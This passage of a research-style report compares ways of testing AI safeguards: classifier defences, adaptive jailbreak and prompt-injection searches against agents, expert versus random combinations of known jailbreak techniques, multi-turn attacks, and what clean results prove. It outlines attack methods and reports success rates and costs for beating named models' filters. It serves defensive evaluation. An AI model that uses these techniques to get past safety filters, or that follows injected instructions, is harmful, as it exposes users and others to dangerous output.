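*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses in the first version of the classifiers. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a filter without access to the prompt. Each filter checked only the prompt or only the reply, so training on more variants might not have been enough.

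The team therefore switched to a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. This improved protection but took 50% more compute than the first version's filters, so the team added a smaller guard model to decide which conversations to send to it. In the final version, a probe that reads the main model's internal activations does this screening. The probe adds almost no compute, because the model has already computed those activations, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external guard model's scores than two external guard models' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone.

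In each round of testing, participants looked for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

| System | Filtering cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
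| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and well established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between some rounds.

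Anthropic's post also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05% with the new system. In the researchers' own comparison, the rebuilt first version refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that baseline is about a third.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version or the staged version. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the paid programme did find one for the staged version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure to find one therefore didn't mean that more capable attackers would fail. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* later presented what its researchers believe is the first fully automated attack to develop universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, though the search set off a relatively large number of the filters' alarms.

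A jailbreak can also work without being universal, so a developer needs to state in advance what the fix is meant to prevent. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands requests in sensitive areas to a less capable model. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim, made shortly after the release, that someone had jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. If one prompt succeeded, a filter meant to stop every harmful answer would have failed, but one meant to stop universal jailbreaks might not have.

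### When the attacker responds to the fix

Few developers of defences have tested them as hard as Anthropic did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Attack success rates for most of these had originally been reported as near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked the kind of attack it thought most likely to work against each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and let it adapt to the system's responses. Most of the attacks were variations on the mutate-and-select loop.

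The twelve defences fall into four groups:

- **Changes to the prompt:** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds optimised safety text.
- **Training on attacks:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about:** Data Sentinel and MELON.

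None of the defenses held up against the new attacks. The published attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but the new attacks reached 96%. Data Sentinel's reported results showed that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attacks evaded it in every case. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

The team also tested defences against prompt injection in AI agents in a controlled comparison on AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces. The table shows the results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario, and its ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one query succeeded.

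| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
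| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The jump from the second column to the third exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the attacker had a single template in the second and up to 800 tries in the third. Even with no defence, the ASR rises from 30% to 100%. It is fairer to compare the defences within the third column. PIGuard lowered the ASR by 29 points, but with it on, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting barely lowered the ASR, though it didn't measurably reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed.

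A fixed attack can also fail to test a defence. The AgentDojo template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so every defence would have appeared perfect, with a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may therefore help some models, but the team warns that the search's results vary a lot between runs and expects that a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too.

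Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition supports using both methods, since people found attacks that the search missed, but it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

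The competition's raw success rates show why a before-and-after comparison needs matching inputs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. Blocking text can't make attacks work better, so the two sets of submissions must have differed, perhaps because different people took part or because participants had improved with practice.

One promising group of defences makes an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't add new steps. Like removing permissions, this approach doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They caution that such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often can't plan its actions until it has read the email or document.

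### New attacks and repeated attempts on agents

US government testers had seen the same gap between old and new attacks in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute), describes tests of an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The testers used AgentDojo, fixed some of its faulty scenarios, and added more serious goals for the attacker, such as running a malicious program or sending out a user's files.

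The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Someone who reran only those attacks would have concluded that the fix worked. The testers and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace. On held-out tasks, the strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Testing on held-out tasks guards against the opposite error, which is overestimating the model's vulnerability because an attack works only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments.

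In the same study, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rate would have been close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because tasks also differ in how much damage they do. Stealing a user's files, for example, does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

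A count of old jailbreaks that still work has the same limitation as the first round of those tests. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security firm 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. These are the firm's own figures, and it lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. The fall is good evidence that known attacks are becoming less effective, but it gives little idea of how long a new one would take to find.

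### What a beatable fix is worth

A determined attacker eventually gets past nearly every fix, but a fix that raises the effort required is still useful because attackers have limited time, skill and patience, and some will give up. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK's AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were barely more resistant, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards rather than from general progress.

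Even a successful jailbreak may be of limited use to an attacker, because disguising the attack can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two disguising attacks on Claude Opus 4, using a test of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker with no expertise can't easily tell which answers are wrong. But the drop differed between the two attacks, so a better disguise might reduce accuracy very little.

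Partial protection is also more effective when a harmful project has many steps. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This advantage disappears if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which can be used at every step, or can retry each question many times.

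The strongest objection to judging a mitigation by the effort needed to beat it is that only the first attacker has to make that effort. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, others can copy it in seconds. The value of a fix that takes 30 hours to beat then depends on both those 30 hours and how quickly the developer can notice and block the jailbreak. Anthropic makes this point about its public challenge, during which it left the filters unchanged. It argues that in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly set off the filters and updated the filters in response.

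The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers gives that argument some support, because it set off many alarms that anyone looking at the overall traffic would have seen. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since filters that judge one exchange at a time struggle against this attack. A test of such monitoring would have to record whether any attempt succeeds and how many attempts an attacker makes before the developer notices. It would also have to account for attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts. Developers see no traffic from models that people download and run themselves, and Davies found open-weight systems 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

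## Comparison with standard red-teaming

Like standard red-teamers, the participants in Anthropic's public challenge followed their own judgement instead of a grid of transformations. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how to divide it between such people and systematic variation.

### How a red-team exercise runs

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team starts each operation by asking what harm might result, given what the system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards to the attacks that could cause that harm. Testing a small model with encoded prompts, for example, is probably a waste of time if the model can't read the code. The setting matters too, because the same model can do more damage summarising patient records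 than helping people write stories.

The team also draws up a threat model, which describes the system, the actor who might cause the harm, the actor's techniques, the weakness that makes them work, and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. In some operations, the testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

The testers then explore freely. In one operation, they used prompt injections in less common languages to discover a system's internal functions. They then hid instructions in other material to make the system write a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private data. Each step depended on what they had learned from the previous one, so nobody could have listed the whole attack in advance. In another operation, they found a weakness outside the model: a video-processing application relied on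 an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems. Rewording prompts would not have exposed it.

Finally, the red team reports the weakness, its impact and the steps that reproduce it. Microsoft's product teams design the fixes, and the red team may then attack the repaired system. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of this process.

### Strengths and weaknesses

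| | Standard red-teaming | Systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Can find new kinds of attack and harm | Finds only what its transformations can produce |
| Coverage | Deep where the testers look, patchy elsewhere | Even across the listed transformations, absent elsewhere |
| Repeatability | Depends on the team, its instructions and its tools | High, if the tester keeps the prompts, settings and judge |
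| Cost | Mostly skilled labour, each time | Mostly preparation, then inexpensive to rerun |
| Tracing a failure to a component | Often hard, because several things change at once | Easier, because the tester can change one filter at a time |
| Realism | Close to a determined attacker | Close to someone reusing known tricks |

Red-teaming's clearest advantage is that it can find new kinds of harm. A fixed test can only measure a harm that someone has already defined. When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's red team connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a voice scam from start to finish. The team would not have arrived at that test by systematically paraphrasing prompts.

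The main weakness of standard red-teaming is that its results are hard to repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's results can depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that current methods have no standard definition of success. If one team finds twelve problems in a system and another finds five in its successor, the developer can't tell whether the system improved or the second team was weaker.

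Red-teaming can also distress testers, who may read a lot of disturbing material. Microsoft's team has processes that let people step away from such work. Automation can reduce the reading but not remove it, because someone still has to check the judge's decisions.

Systematic variation is less realistic than standard red-teaming, but it does resemble some real attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of phishing pages that had fooled an automated detector. The attackers had mostly used simple changes, such as cropping images or stretching a logo, which a program could easily generate. Systematic variation is much less like an attack in which someone reads each refusal and changes their approach.

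The two methods also overlap in practice. Microsoft's team chose to test an image generator for gender bias and wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without stating their gender. It then measured any bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the pictures by hand.

### Expert and random combinations of known attacks

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has measured how much an expert's judgement adds when the attack techniques are already known. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) brings together 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional document with a gap for the model to fill. The rest are additions, such as personas, encodings and other changes of form, and scripted follow-up messages.

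These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500, leaving out techniques that seldom work. Both sets covered the core strategies about evenly.

The researchers counted combinations, each of which can be applied to any seed request. They had 360 seed requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counts as a "universal jailbreak" for a model if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain, so a combination that works only on cyber requests can be "universal". To reduce the number of model calls, the researchers tried every combination on eight requests per domain, retested the promising combinations on 24 others, and used all 72 only for those that still looked promising.

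| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert set was half the size. Per combination, the expert's choices succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini.

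The 385 successful combinations represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses, because the red-teamer kept reusing the same favourite techniques. The red-teamer's combinations also succeeded in much the same places as those from the random search. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two vulnerable models with the five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

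The expert red-teamer had to use the same 67 techniques and fix each combination in advance, and could not write new messages in response to the model's replies. The experiment therefore measures skill at choosing among known attacks, which is only part of red-teaming. A program might learn some of that skill from the results of the random combinations, which show how much each technique raises or lowers the success rate. Dropping the unhelpful techniques and drawing another 1,000 combinations would show how much this narrows the gap with the expert.

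The test found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations, which is good evidence that such jailbreaks are rare on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work, or 300,000 out of 100 million. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The security firm 0DIN reported 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, though they may not meet FAR.AI's definition of universal.

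The judge probably made all the counts too low. On 600 replies labelled by FAR.AI's staff, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it misses that share of every combination's successes, a combination that works on 90% of requests will score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third, even a combination that always works would average 67%. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. But the misses can't be spread evenly across combinations, because ten expert combinations passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

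On Grok 4.5, the attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology, but about as many as before, or more, in the other four domains. Because the attacks were the same, the comparison shows where the newer model had improved and where it hadn't. This would have been hard to show with a new red-team exercise involving different people.

### What the cost estimates mean

FAR.AI's main cost figure is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, so the researchers also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

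cost ≈ price per call × calls per combination × combinations tried

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tests each combination on eight requests, retests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first reliable one. It also accounts for near-duplicates, because ten successful combinations that are versions of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ones. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without the eight-request screening, the median cost across domains for Grok rises from $164 to $925. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on the assumptions, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting tested.

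*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, probably using the simple average. The second method gives $206. The post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, which is a stronger claim than the technical report makes. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

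For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. That figure is a poor guide to what an attacker who searches differently would spend. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude a red-teamer's wages. They aren't enough to determine whether expert or random search costs less per jailbreak.

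### Single prompts and whole conversations

FAR.AI's follow-up messages were the same whatever the model had replied. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compare single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows ASR by attempts for six of the models.

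| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had the highest, but the two looked equally vulnerable on single prompts. A buyer who compared only single-prompt scores would have missed this difference.

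With Grok's reasoning setting on, its multi-turn attack success rate was 44.83 percentage points lower, but its single-prompt rate was only about 10 points lower. The rest of the test stayed the same, so the setting probably caused both drops. A red-team report that gives a model's name but not its settings may therefore describe a different system from the one a customer uses.

The results don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. An attacker with several turns can open with a prompt that works on its own, so extra turns shouldn't make attacks less successful. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models had a lower attack success rate in conversations. The two sets of attacks must have differed in more than length, and Conley and Chang say they deliberately included difficult prompts. A better comparison would use the same seed requests and the same number of calls in both tests.

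The stated confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat every multi-turn attack as independent when there were nearly five attacks per conversation.

The study tested models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says these guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

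Even where multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn ones, a single technique may be responsible. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that can make payments, counts transfers that the agent wasn't permitted to make. At the middle difficulty levels, attacks with forged receipts caused 1 such transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn ones. For prompt injection, the figures were 1 in 1,358 and 1 in 1,341. The other categories also changed little, so an average across all categories would have made multi-turn attacks look more dangerous in general.

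Cisco's results varied less by strategy. Average success rates for its five conversational strategies ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, so no one strategy explains the high multi-turn rates. The benchmarks also measure different failures, such as an agent sending money and a model writing something harmful.

Anthropic has also criticised tests that rely on single prompts. According to Business Standard, an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 gives the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless even though the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people. The paper recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any reply is inappropriate.

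Using a simulated user that adapts during the conversation makes systematic variation more like red-teaming, but gives testers less control. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so testers need to compare conversations of similar length. The simulated user may also respond differently when a filter changes, so testers who want to measure the filter's effect should also replay a fixed set of recorded conversations.

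### People and programs on the same task

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks by users of Crucible, a public site run by the security company Dreadnode. Users try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break other rules. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. If each user's work on a challenge counts as one case, users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they automated their attacks, compared with 47.6% of those in which they worked by hand.

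The gap is hard to interpret, partly because more than half of the cases counted as automated also included manual work. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the fully automated ones.

The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated. They first labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to help label the rest. Someone who gave up after three prompts therefore counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so the comparison partly reflects how long people persisted.

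Users also chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall gap is unlikely to come from a few unusual challenges. But some of those rates are based on only one or two automated successes.

Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for solutions that used a program. But people rarely write programs for challenges they can solve by hand in two minutes, so manual work may not be faster on the same challenge.

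Two cases from the study show how the methods differ. One automated session extracted protected data from a database on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. In a different challenge, a person got a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. A program could have done this only if someone had given it the idea or a way to generate it.

A fair comparison would give both methods equal resources, but the result depends on whether those are measured in attempts, time or money. In a hypothetical example, a specialist earns $100 an hour and sends 20 prompts an hour, at $5 per prompt, while an automated program's prompts cost one cent each. The specialist may well find more vulnerabilities if each gets 100 attempts, but a budget of $500 each would still buy the specialist only 100 attempts while giving the program 50,000.

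The right comparison depends on which attacker the developer is worried about. If the service suspends accounts after a few blocked prompts, success within a few attempts matters most. If attackers can run the model on their own computers, only their budget limits the number of attempts. Skill is harder to equalise than attempts or budget. *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, compared hundreds of people in a competition with one run of an attack program.

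### How much a clean result proves

When neither people nor programs find a failure, the developer still needs to know how reassuring that is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out by comparing two possibilities: that the system fails at some worrying rate *p*, or at half that rate. After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by:

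((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has that rate by about 0.07, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 460,514 for 0.001%. Systematic variation can therefore provide good evidence against common failures, but not against very rare ones, which may matter most if the harm is catastrophic. Variants that share a template provide weaker evidence.

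Red-teaming needs a different calculation because the attempts aren't independent. A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. That trial may still provide strong evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of systems with unacceptable risk and 10% of those with acceptable risk. If it fails, the odds that the system's risk is unacceptable fall to a ninth of what they were. At a worrying rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much.

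Suppose instead that the campaign would break 90% of unacceptable systems and 85% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall by only a third. Even five independent failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. Kaur's percentages are illustrative and don't describe a real team, but the argument shows that a high ASR alone doesn't make a red team's failure to break a system reassuring.

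To estimate such percentages, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro provide a rough control for FAR.AI's test, because attacks that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on them. The test can therefore detect at least some weak safeguards, but it might miss a subtler weakness.

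A clean result also applies only to inputs like those tested. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that ordinary queries are a poor stand-in for attacks but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

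A reproduced failure is more conclusive because it shows that the system can fail, but the tester still has to measure how often it fails and on which requests.

### Using the methods together

One of Microsoft's findings shows how standard red-teaming can lead to tests that vary prompts and filters. The red team found that a model which usually refused dangerous requests as text often answered them when the words appeared in a picture. This revealed a new kind of input to worry about, but not how widespread the weakness was or what would stop it.

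A tester could turn the finding into a transformation and apply it to a few hundred seed requests, sending each one both as text and as pictures with different lettering, backgrounds and languages. If most of the pictures succeed regardless of how they look, the model's safety training probably doesn't cover images well. If only faint or distorted lettering succeeds, the model or a filter may be failing to read the words. Harmless pictures, such as ordinary photographs of signs and documents, belong in the same test.

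The next step is to run the same pictures with different filter configurations. A filter that reads text in images might stop most of the failures, or the existing output filter might already catch them. When red-teamers then attack the chosen fix, any new method they find can be added as another transformation.

Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can be a precursor to automated, quantitative tests. Timm and colleagues similarly recommend turning red-team discoveries into reusable templates. Automated tests can also lead to manual investigation. For example, the grid might show that translation fails on its own but succeeds whenever the request also asks for a table, and a person could then look into why.

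Red-teaming is the better first step for a new product that can read email or spend money, because nobody yet knows which failures to put in a grid. For an update to an existing model, rerunning the saved variants first is an easy way to find old weaknesses that have returned, and it leaves the red team free to look for new ones.
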